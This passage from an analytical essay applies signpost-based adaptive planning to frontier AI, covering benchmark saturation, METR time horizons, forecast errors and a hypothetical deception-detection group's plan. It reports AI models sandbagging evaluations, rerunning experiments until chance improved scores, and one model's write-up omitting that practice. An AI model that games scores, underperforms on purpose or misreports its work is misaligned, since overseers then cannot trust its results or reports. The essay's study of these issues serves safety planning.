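OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, arguing that GPT-5.6 Sol struggled to learn during a game because the harness discarded its reasoning and cut off the older parts of the conversation. OpenAI's products do neither. When GPT-6 Astra appeared, many people compared its score of 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two scores came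 from different setups. In the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent.

If a plan had set a trigger at 90 percent, it would have fired on 2 September in the adapted setup but still not by mid-November in the standard setup, where the best score was then 79 percent. Tide gauges don't have this problem, because sea level does not depend on the software that records it.

The standard setup is better for following a trend, since it treats all models alike. But the best available setup matters more for a trigger meant to prevent harm, because people who misuse a model will choose whatever software makes it most capable. Such a trigger could fire without any new model. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the firm connected Opus 5 to its own harness and completed every level. Opus 5 came out in July with an official score of 30 percent. Much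 of the ability that seemed to arrive in September was therefore available about six weeks earlier to anyone with the right software.

Planners would have to specify more than the harness. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the foundation tested Opus 5 at only one reasoning level because it had little time. The foundation also changed the standard prompt in June without retesting six earlier models, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. A written trigger therefore needs to fix the prompt, the reasoning level and the spending limit, or require testers to retest old models when any of these change.

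Developers may also train their models on similar puzzles, which can inflate scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests this as a plausible reason for the July jump and notes that Opus 5 improved much less on an independent test. Scores can also be too low because of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Mowshowitz lists this among the worries about GPT-6.2 Astra. RAND's requirement that a signpost be genuine applies to both problems.

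Even a genuine score of 100 percent gives a safety planner only part of the information they want. Mowshowitz finds the same model bad at working out what its users want. ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. In the terms Raso and colleagues used for river floods, the score is easy to observe, but its relevance to any particular danger is uncertain.

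### How quickly the tests filled up

Scores on the first ARC-AGI test were misleadingly stable at first. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), they stayed below 20 percent for five years, until 2024. By June 2026, the best score was 98.5 percent.

Its successor, ARC-AGI-2, remained a useful test for about a year. In May 2025 the leading reasoning model, OpenAI's o3, scored 3 percent, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) advised treating scores below 5 percent as noise. The best commercial model reached 37.6 percent that December (ARC Prize, 2025) and 89 percent the following June. If the same 5 percent floor applies to ARC-AGI-3, the first meaningful score in the standard setup came on 9 July 2026. Eight weeks later, a model in the adapted setup scored close to the maximum.

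Harder test questions do not necessarily stay difficult for AI models longer. FrontierMath is the research group Epoch AI's test of extremely difficult mathematics problems. On its hardest tier, Anthropic's best model scored below 10 percent in early 2026, and a successor reached 88 percent within months, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

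When scores on a test near the maximum, a planner can replace it with a harder one, but scores on the new test start near zero and have no history. The planner cannot simply reuse the old trigger value, because a score of 30 percent on one test has no fixed equivalent on the next.

### METR's time horizon

A time horizon avoids part of this difficulty by measuring ability in hours instead of percentages. METR gives a model tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), METR researcher David Rein discussed Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes at a 50 percent success rate, which means the model is estimated to succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a person that long. The model itself may take far less time.

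To find the horizon, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. A simple form of the curve is:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If h is 5 hours and b is 1, the chance is 80 percent for tasks of 1 hour 15 minutes. If b is 2, the curve is steeper and the chance is 80 percent for tasks of 2 hours 30 minutes. The 80 percent horizon is shorter than the 50 percent horizon by an amount that depends on the slope.

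That slope is a source of error. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that other reasonable curves would lower recent 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. The choice of tasks shifts the estimates more, often by a factor of two in either direction, because only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours.

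The errors are worst for the strongest models. METR can find the limit of a model's ability only if the model fails some tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. It added tasks in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. The 80 percent horizon stays within the reliable range for longer. It reached three hours in April, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

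In March 2025, METR estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shortened this to about 4.3 months for the period since 2023, and *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that update, gives about 3.5 months for the most recent models. METR had already suspected a faster trend when it published the first estimate, but had only six data points to support it. Confirming it took ten months, during which horizons could have doubled two or three times.

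A planner can also use doubling times to convert measurement error into calendar time. If capability doubles every four months, an error of a factor of two makes the estimate four months early or late. The interval of 5 to 66 hours covers 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress.

### Pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of measure on 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code:

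Loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next piece of text)

A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39, and one that always gives it one half has a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it is 4 for the first model and 2 for the second.

Loss is useful as a signpost because it does not run out of hard tasks as quickly as a benchmark does, and developers can measure it before they turn the base model into a product. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. If the new pace held, a level of loss that had seemed seven years away would be one year away.

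The public learned of this only in late November, when the faster trend was most of a year old. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement on its private code, and a planner would still have to work out which level of loss corresponds to a dangerous ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it.

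Measures can also disagree about whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an earlier study of four measures, found acceleration in three. A single steady trend best fitted the results of the fourth, which allowed models only five attempts at each piece of code and no outside tools. A planner who relied on the fourth measure would have assumed a slower rate of progress and expected more warning.

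### Warning time when a measure doubles

For a measure that doubles steadily, the warning time depends on the ratio between the threshold and the signal:

Warning time = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ signal)

A signal set at one eighth of the threshold comes three doublings before the threshold. That gives 12 months of warning if the measure doubles every four months, and six months if it doubles every two. With four-month doublings, an action that takes 18 months needs a signal 4.5 doublings ahead, at about 1/23 of the threshold.

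| Time the action takes | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1/1.8 of the threshold | 1/2.8 | 1/8 |
| 12 months | 1/3.3 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| 18 months | 1/6 | 1/23 | 1/512 |

If the sea is 100 millimetres below a threshold and rising by 5 millimetres a year, a planner has 20 years of warning. If the rate doubles to 10 millimetres a year, the planner has only 10. To regain the lost time, the planner can move the signal from 100 to 200 millimetres below the threshold, a level that a tide gauge can measure just as well.

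If a measure's doubling time halves, the planner has to square the ratio of signal to threshold to keep the same warning time. For example, to keep 12 months of warning when the doubling time falls from four months to two, the planner has to move the signal from 1/8 of the threshold to 1/64. On a percentage test, a score that low could easily be meaningless.

Suppose a plan must have new safeguards in place before models reach a 50 percent horizon of 160 hours, about a month of human work, and the safeguards take 18 months to build. If the horizon doubles every four months, the signal to start building should be set at about 7 hours, which METR's tasks can measure. The horizon would pass 16 hours about five months later, and for the remaining 13 months nobody could reliably tell how close models were to the threshold. If the horizon doubles every two months, the signal should be set at 19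 minutes, far below the horizon of Opus 4.5, so work on the safeguards should already have started.

If the planner set the signal at 7 hours and the doubling time then fell to two months, the warning would last nine months and the safeguards would be nine months late. A reading of half the true value would shorten the warning by another two months.

### Do condition-based triggers escape bad forecasts?

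Forecasts of AI progress have recently erred by more than that. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated the pace of progress, including superforecasters, people chosen for their strong forecasting records. Company leaders slightly overestimated it.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
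| METR's 80% horizon | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | median AI researcher surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd blames two mistakes for the slow forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend of the previous year would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new. Todd also underrated small gains at the bottom of a scale. Under steady exponential progress, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20. The ARC-AGI-3 scores from May to late July look almost flat and then suddenly steep on an ordinary chart, but each leading score in the table was between three and six times the one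 before. However, the earliest scores were so low that a careful reader might have dismissed them as noise.

Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, which was almost exactly right. Forecasts were 20 points too low for a cybersecurity test and about 13 points too low for a test of simple computer tasks.

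A trigger based on a condition can fire even if the forecast date is wrong. Suppose a planner had used Todd's FrontierMath forecasts to prepare for a score of 94 percent, and had decided to start work when models reached 40 percent. A straight line between the forecasts puts 40 percent in mid-2027 and 94 percent about three years later. Work scheduled for mid-2027 would have started about nine months after models reached 94 percent, while the trigger would have started it at the end of 2025, about 18 months earlier than scheduled.

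But it would then have had only about nine months to finish, instead of three years. The trigger fired at the intended score, but the planner had chosen that score by assuming the wrong rate of progress. Condition-based triggers therefore avoid errors in the starting date but not in the warning time. An action that took six months would still have finished in time, but one that took two years would have been badly late.

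Capability measures also depend on assumptions about what a score means. Todd had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known solutions, as in FrontierMath, and making new discoveries, and gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. A planner who shared that view would have treated a high FrontierMath score as an early signal that such discoveries were still years away. Models solved a major open problem in the same month that they reached 94 percent on FrontierMath.

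The planner can correct the rate as evidence arrives. In the FrontierMath example, the trigger fired 18 months ahead of schedule, which was a sign that the remaining warning would also be shorter than planned. The planner can use the doubling time as a second signpost, like the rate of sea-level rise for the Afsluitdijk, and recalculate every decision node when the doubling time changes. However, METR needed ten months to confirm a change it already suspected, which is longer than the whole warning in the FrontierMath example.

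RAND's rule of counting back from the earliest plausible failure suggests using the fastest plausible doubling time instead of the best estimate. If that is two months, a signal at one eighth of the threshold gives planners only six months to act, because three doublings remain. Actions that take longer have to start before the signal, or planners have to do enough of the work beforehand that they can finish the rest in six months.

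## A research group's AI safety plan put through both methods

Writers on online forums were recommending these methods for AI safety before any AI company wrote triggers into its policies. In *How to think about an uncertain future*, weeatquince (2020) described RAND's tools to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. In weeatquince's view, people planning for the long-term future rely too much on expected-value calculations, which multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. When nobody knows the probabilities, weeatquince prefers to prepare, adapt and watch for signs that a plan should change.

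The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that he did not see people in the movement making this mistake. He also defended forecasts that could change a decision. For example, if a study had found explosive economic growth very unlikely this century, a major funder would have had reason to move money from AI to other risks. The two positions are compatible, because assumption-based planning also needs an estimate of how soon an assumption could fail.

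Later forum posts proposed exploratory modelling for AI governance. A computer simulates thousands of possible futures in which developers, users and regulators each follow their own rules. Analysts look for the kinds of future in which a policy fails, and planners then choose signposts for those futures. The results depend on the rules written into the model, and any mistakes in the model affect every organisation that uses it.

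A careful person might well take most of these steps without the methods. The methods add a written record of each assumption, the evidence that would count against it and the date by which somebody must respond. This record makes it harder to reinterpret bad news to fit the plan, but it is worth the effort only if it changes a decision.

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) comes close to the first three steps of RAND's method. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop in July 2025 on how far AI could automate AI research. The report sets out the assumptions behind the experts' disagreements and the evidence that could help settle them.

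### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid restrictive rules on AI for now and build the capacity to regulate it later. They start from five assumptions:

- AI could transform society within about ten years.
- Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance.
- Nobody knows how or when it will arrive, or how best to govern it.
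- It will eventually need some regulation, because it has military as well as civilian uses.
- Governments need a long time to build the institutions for this.

In RAND's terms, the proposal is a hedging action, and it can't wait because of the fifth assumption. The measures include reporting requirements for developers, protection for whistleblowers, legal definitions that officials can update quickly, and government tests of new models. Winter and Bullock also want voluntary standards for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Bullock (2026) adds that governments need to hire experts, and notes that Britain's AI Security Institute has ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

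Bullock expects objections from both sides. People who are confident that strict rules are worth their downsides will find the proposal too weak, while libertarians may doubt that agencies will leave new powers unused, which Bullock cannot promise. A reader of the article thought a June 2026 US Supreme Court ruling would also make it hard to build an expert staff. The Court ruled that the Federal Trade Commission, which has done much of the country's technology regulation, is no longer independent of the president.

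Another reader observed that the harder problem is deciding when to use the new capacity. A government could adopt every measure and still have no agreed sign that it was time to regulate. Mengesha's registry, in which organisations file their thresholds and responses in advance, would fill part of this gap. The research group's plan also gives no lead times, although its argument depends on them. If an expert agency takes four years to build and transformative AI arrives in two, the agency will not be ready for the first decisions.

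### A three-year plan

To see how both methods would work for a much smaller organisation, suppose that a group of 20 people studies how to detect deception by AI models. Its plan runs from January 2027 to December 2029. In the first year the group develops detection methods, in the second it applies them to the strongest models it can get, and in the third it turns the results into tests that governments could require. The group, its schedule and its lead times are invented, but the evidence from 2026 is real.

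The plan has three load-bearing assumptions: people will do most of the research throughout, the group can study models close to the frontier, and governments will have time to use its results. If any of these proved false, the group would have to change what its staff do.

### Will people still do most of the research?

In two tests in 2026, AI agents worked on whole research projects. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training technique and gave each model 3,000 hours on AI chips. They compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left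 this out, and Fable 5's mentioned it only in passing.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents questions from two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the agents' answers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with only logistical help until they had a draft. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When its own AI reviewer criticised the work, the agent narrowed its claims instead of rethinking them.

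Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. However, a repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. Newer models also fall short on some real work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of six models tested in November, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met its standard for an employee.

Evidence from inside the companies supports the opposite view. The Decoder reports that, by Anthropic's own account, people make only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in its work. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", and it aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028, according to the Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration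 over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew the boldest conclusion from METR's estimate. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, though their methods give different dates. By "superhuman" they mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

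| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's main model, fitted to METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growing research speed-up for each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Levels of automation reported by Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |

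The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several depend on the same estimate or on Anthropic's own data. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had just reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had barely changed. In the first quarter of the year, by contrast, Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Because this date can move by more than a year in three months, it is a poor basis for a fixed schedule.

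Owen and Bye disagree with the forecast of imminent automation. In October they judged that AI was far from automating AI research, though they called its progress exceptionally fast. They gave no date. The two models in their main test already had successors, which still failed to solve the task fully even though they had probably seen the human paper during training.

The research group does not have to decide who is right. OpenAI's target date falls well within the period the plan covers, so the assumption is vulnerable. The evidence suggests that the group should reword the assumption. Agents already do much of the engineering, but in both tests they were bad at choosing what to pursue and judging what they had found. The plan depends on people continuing to do those two things better than AI.

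The group can test this with its own work. Before publishing a result, it gives the original question to an agent, and the staff who did the research review the agent's paper. Suppose it runs these tests in rounds of four and sets the trigger at two or more acceptances in a round. The chance of a false alarm is then 18 percent if agents can do one project in five, and the chance of a miss is also 18 percent if they can do three in five. The early signal could be a finding that the staff would want to use. Reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues found a few minor results of interest, so by that standard it has already appeared.

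A second signpost is Owen and Bye's test, which they plan to expand and repeat. Suppose a strong score would appear eight months before agents became better than the group's staff at choosing and judging research. Owen and Bye published their results about four months after Fable 5's release, so waiting for their next results could leave the group only four months. The group needs six months to switch to supervising automated research, because staff have to write procedures, plant errors to test their checks, and find money for computing. Under RAND's logic tree, the group should therefore consider acting now. If it tested each new model itself within a month of the model's release, it would have seven months and could wait.

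Counting back removes this choice. If the assumption could fail in July 2027, the group must start six months earlier, in January, whether or not it has seen a signal. If the assumption failed in February, even starting on the plan's first day would be five months too late.

As a hedge, the group can assign three people to build and test the new procedures. Before choosing a shaping action, it must decide whether it wants people to keep their lead. Automated researchers might solve safety problems faster, but Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align such systems (make them reliably pursue the goals people intend). The group could publish its planted-error tests, which would give developers a reason not to delegate safety judgments to agents that fail the tests. This is a weak shaping action because developers can ignore it.

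### Will the group have models to study?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and examine its internal workings. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by how long ago the best publicly available closed model reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the typical lag at 4.4 months and reports that the US government debated a ban but decided against it.

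The true gap may be larger, since companies may reach these scores earlier with private models. Access to the best public models can also end suddenly. Raschka puts Fable 5's release around 9 June. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reported on 26 June that a US export-control directive was keeping Fable 5 from the public and that OpenAI was offering its own new model only to trusted partners. A group that planned to study Fable 5 would have had about 17 days at most before losing access.

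The lag is a useful signpost only if the group measures it consistently. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day. A trigger at 90 days would have fired on 30 November even though the group's access had not changed. The lag on the day of release would be a better measure. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, so a trigger at 180 days would not have fired for any of them.

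The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in days stays the same. Mozilla's figures, a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, imply that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the doubling time for closed models halved and the lag didn't change, that ratio would rise to about 3. The group should therefore record both the lag and the ratio.

The second signpost is any official proposal to restrict access, but the June directive shows that this may not give the group enough warning to act. The group can copy an open-weight model in days, but a ban might prevent that, so it should keep copies now. In this example, a research agreement with a developer would take nine months to negotiate. If access ended without warning, the agreement would come too late to prevent a long gap, so following the tree again leads the group to consider acting now.

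The shaping action is to negotiate for access. As a hedge, the group can repeat each experiment on an older model and its successor to find out how much the lag matters. If a method for detecting deception works on both Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, losing access to the newest model may do less harm. If it fails on the newer one, even a three-month lag is a serious problem.

### Will governments have time?

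Governments can act quickly with powers they already have, as the directive on Fable 5 shows, but new rules based on research take longer. The group's tests are due in December 2029. If a government then needs 18 months to turn them into a requirement, the requirement would take effect in mid-2031.

Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. To have a requirement in force by then, governments would have needed the finished tests in mid-2026, before the plan began. If they had until the end of 2030, they would still need the tests by mid-2029, six months before the research group expects to finish them.

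Delays by AI companies may provide some extra time. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* summarises news reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model and set a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. OpenAI called for a slower pace but committed to no concrete measures. If these delays grew into a general slowdown, the condition that the 2027 forecasts depend on would no longer hold.

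One signpost is a leading developer's declaration that AI is greatly accelerating its research, such as Anthropic's in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Tom Davidson in which superintelligence follows in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. On that estimate, the group has until about November 2027. A new rule takes 18 months, so the group should consider acting now if it wants one. There is still time for a short testing guide that an agency could adopt under its existing powers. If the guide takes three months, the group can start it as late as August 2027.

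The other signpost is whether any agency has the staff and legal authority to use such a guide. If none does, the shaping action is to support the kind of capacity that Winter and Bullock propose, for example by training officials. The hedge is to publish a rough version of the tests in the first six months instead of saving all the results for the third year. Rough tests may mislead officials, so the group would have to state which kinds of deception the tests cannot detect.

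### How long does an outside assessment take?

The logic tree works better with real lead times than with invented ones. High-grade security for model weights is an obvious example to use, but Anthropic's policy gives no completion date for that work. METR's assessment of Anthropic has a documented duration of 11 weeks, or 77 days.

| Warning | Length | Result for a 77-day assessment |
|---|---|---|
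| Anthropic's waiting period on AI self-improvement | 14 days | 63 days late |
| From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 84 days | 7 days to spare |
| From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | 69 days | 8 days late |
| A signal six months ahead | about 182 days | 105 days to spare |

An assessment that starts when a new model comes out will therefore finish at about the time the next one appears. It may take longer, because the 11 weeks do not include the time needed to agree on access. METR published its view of Anthropic's models of 15 July on 5 November, 16 weeks later.

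METR could reduce the delay by keeping access agreements in force and collecting the same data continuously, so that each assessment only has to cover what has changed. The research group could not easily do this work alone, because assessing one company with a team the size of METR's would take an eighth of the group's staff.

The same test can limit how long work on securing model weights may take, even without a documented lead time. If a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in July 2027, security work that starts in January 2027 must be finished within six months. A developer that needs longer should start sooner or delay the model.

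### A map of three actions

The group's three main courses of action are to continue human-led research, supervise automated research, or concentrate on urgent evaluation and policy support. The dates in this map are for either a fast future based on the AI Futures Project's forecasts or a slow one in which none of the assumptions fails before the plan ends.

| Action | What ends it | Fast future | Slow future | What it closes off |
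|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue human-led research | Agents reach the group's trigger for choosing and judging research | July 2027 | after 2029 | Nothing at first, but delay uses up the six months needed to prepare for supervision |
| Supervise automated research | Staff miss too many planted errors, or lose access to strong agents | end of 2027 | after 2029 | Staff lose practice in doing research themselves; access agreements may restrict policy advice |
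| Urgent evaluation and policy support | Governments and companies have made the main decisions | end of 2027 | after 2029 | Long projects stop, so the group soon has no unpublished questions for testing agents |

The restriction on policy advice could cause lock-in like the choice of pumps at the IJsselmeer. To supervise the strongest agents, the group might sign an agreement that lets a developer remove confidential information from the group's publications, as METR did with Anthropic. If the group later moved to policy work, officials might want the evidence it could not share. Before signing, it should negotiate the right to brief governments. Moving from policy work to supervising agents is also risky, since a developer might refuse access to a group that had campaigned for strict rules.

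The assumptions could also fail together. Faster automation of research would shorten the time available to governments, so the group should plan for this combination, as Dewar and colleagues advise when a combination clearly matters. In the fast future, the group would be ready to supervise automated research in July 2027, only about five months before AI could outperform experts at almost everything. That would leave governments too little time to turn the results into rules, so the group should move directly from human-led research to evaluation and policy.

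If automated researchers arrived in March 2028, OpenAI's target date, the group could move to supervision first, which it would have to start preparing for by September 2027. It could then move to policy work when it had results officials could use. In the slow future, it could continue human-led research until the end of the plan.

All three routes can begin the same way. From January 2027, 14 people continue the research, three build the procedures for supervising agents, and three write the rough tests for governments. The group reviews this division of staff in June 2027, after two rounds of agent tests. It would hold the review earlier if agents reached the trigger, a government restricted access to models, or a developer reported another large acceleration.

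### Results that depend on invented numbers

Some of these answers would survive large errors in the group's estimates, while others would not.

| Result | Invented inputs | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Start preparing for supervision in January 2027 | six-month lead time | With three months, the start moves to April; with a failure date in mid-2028, it moves to about January 2028 |
| Wait for an in-house test, but not for a published one | eight months between signal and failure; six-month lead time | With more than ten months between them, either test is early enough |
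| Set the trigger at two acceptances in four | agents' success rates of one in five and three in five | Rates closer together would make both errors more common |
| Keep copies of open-weight models now | none | A guaranteed period of notice before any ban |
| Finished tests come too late for a deadline at the end of 2030 | delivery in 2029; 18 months to make a rule | The tests are in time if the rule takes 12 months or less |
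| A 77-day assessment takes about as long as the gap between models | none | Slower releases or continuous assessment |
| Go directly to policy work in the fast future | the group's schedule and all its lead times | Faster supervision, or officials who can use results immediately |

The invented lead times are the easiest inputs to improve. The group could time its first round of agent tests and its first negotiation for access, and ask officials how long their last comparable rule took. It could then redraw the map before the review in June.

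## What the army, water and AI cases share and where they differ

A plan that relies on signposts needs five things. Planners must be able to define failure in advance, and something observable must change before the failure. The warning time must exceed the lead time. When the signal comes, the next action must still be available, and a body with authority must take it.

| Condition | US Army | Dutch water | Thames | Frontier AI |
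|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure defined in advance | partly: an assumption breaks | yes for floods, no for fresh water | yes | partly: thresholds for models, but not for when safeguards fail |
| Something observable moves first | for weapons, rarely for politics | yes, except perhaps for ice collapse | yes | for general ability, less clearly for particular dangers |
| Warning exceeds lead time | depends on the action | usually | narrowly, or not at all on officials' latest dates | mainly for safeguards prepared beforehand |
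| Next action still available | not tested | if planners protect land and lake levels | if the Agency secures land | partly: nobody can recall published weights |
| A body with authority acts | yes, within the Army | yes | partly: others own many of the walls | each developer controls only its own models |

### Defining failure

Flood planners have the easiest task because they work to fixed standards. Dutch freshwater planners and the Army had no such standards, but the Army could ask which assumptions its written plan depended on.

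Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give a reason to doubt that AI planners can do the same. They treat AI as a complex system, in which many parts interact and the behaviour of the whole is hard to infer from the parts. Damage in such systems can spread, as when a power cut disables the internet, which then causes more power cuts. A list of dangerous abilities could miss an important failure that comes from the connections between systems rather than from any one model.

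Planners can define the failure of a policy without describing the catastrophe that might follow. A dike's owner specifies the water level the dike must withstand and need not predict which streets would flood. Similarly, an AI developer could say that a filter against dangerous requests has failed once outside testers can get past it in less than 40 hours. This approach works for each safeguard separately, but it leaves out any harm that no safeguard addresses.

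### Finding something that moves first

The sea rises for decades before it overtops a wall, and the Army could expect a rival to test a weapon years before using it. Measures of AI ability also change over time, but they may not show which abilities are coming. Kolt and colleagues point out that training loss falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, while particular abilities can appear suddenly. OpenAI's o3 solved over 25 percent of the FrontierMath problems, while earlier models had solved 2 percent. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain beyond AI for several years.

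A jump in a score can partly reflect how the test is marked, as on ARC-AGI-3. Planners can reduce this problem by giving credit for each stage of a dangerous task, so that the score shows when a model can complete four stages out of ten, before any model can complete all ten. They can also monitor the safeguard itself, for example by counting how many planted errors human reviewers miss. Some dangers may still arrive without a signal, but Dutch planners have the same difficulty with Antarctic ice and still use signposts for the rest of their plan.

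### Comparing warning time with lead time

AI changes faster than the sea, but a planner needs to know whether it changes faster than people can respond. Dividing the warning time by the lead time lets us compare cases that unfold over decades with cases that unfold over days. A ratio above 1 means there is enough time. For the two barriers, the warning time in the table is the number of years from 2026 to the expected failure.

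| Action | Time available | Lead time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the Maeslant barrier | 29 years | 20–30 years | 1.0–1.5 |
| Replace it after affordable improvements | 51 years | 20–30 years | 1.7–2.6 |
| Replace the Thames Barrier by the published date | 44 years | 30 years | 1.5 |
| Replace it by the dates officials reportedly gave ministers | 24–34 years | 30 years | 0.8–1.1 |
| Assess an Anthropic model before its successor appears | 69–84 days | 77 days | 0.9–1.1 |
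| Finish a six-month action between FrontierMath scores of 40 and 94 percent | 9 months | 6 months | 1.5 |
| Finish a two-year action between the same scores | 9 months | 24 months | 0.4 |

On the officials' dates, the Thames Barrier has about the same ratio as METR's assessment of Anthropic, so a 30-year construction project and an 11-week assessment can be equally short of time. These ratios are not a record of how often warnings have come in time, because the last two lead times are illustrative and the barrier dates are forecasts.

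The more serious worry about AI is that warning time could shrink relative to response time while a plan is under way. If AI doubles the pace of AI research, the warning time halves, but a negotiation or a parliamentary vote takes as long as before. Kolt and colleagues argue that by the time people understand what an AI system can do, it may be too late to intervene effectively. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best early, when officials know least about the disease.

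AI can also shorten some lead times. Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months, with 6 months of software work followed by 6 of negotiation, and the warning time is also 12 months. If AI doubles the speed of both AI progress and the software work, the warning time shrinks to 6 months and the lead time to 9, so the ratio of warning time to lead time falls from 1 to 0.67. But if the developer has already finished the negotiation, only 3 months of work remain and the ratio rises to 2. Anthropic was in a similar position in May 2025, when it could turn on its stricter safeguards as it released a model. AI plans can therefore meet this condition if their owners complete the slow work before the signal.

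### Keeping the next action available

At the IJsselmeer, installing large pumps could have ruled out raising the lake's level, and on the Thames, new buildings could take up land needed for a barrier. Planners can usually foresee the loss of such options and pay to keep them open.

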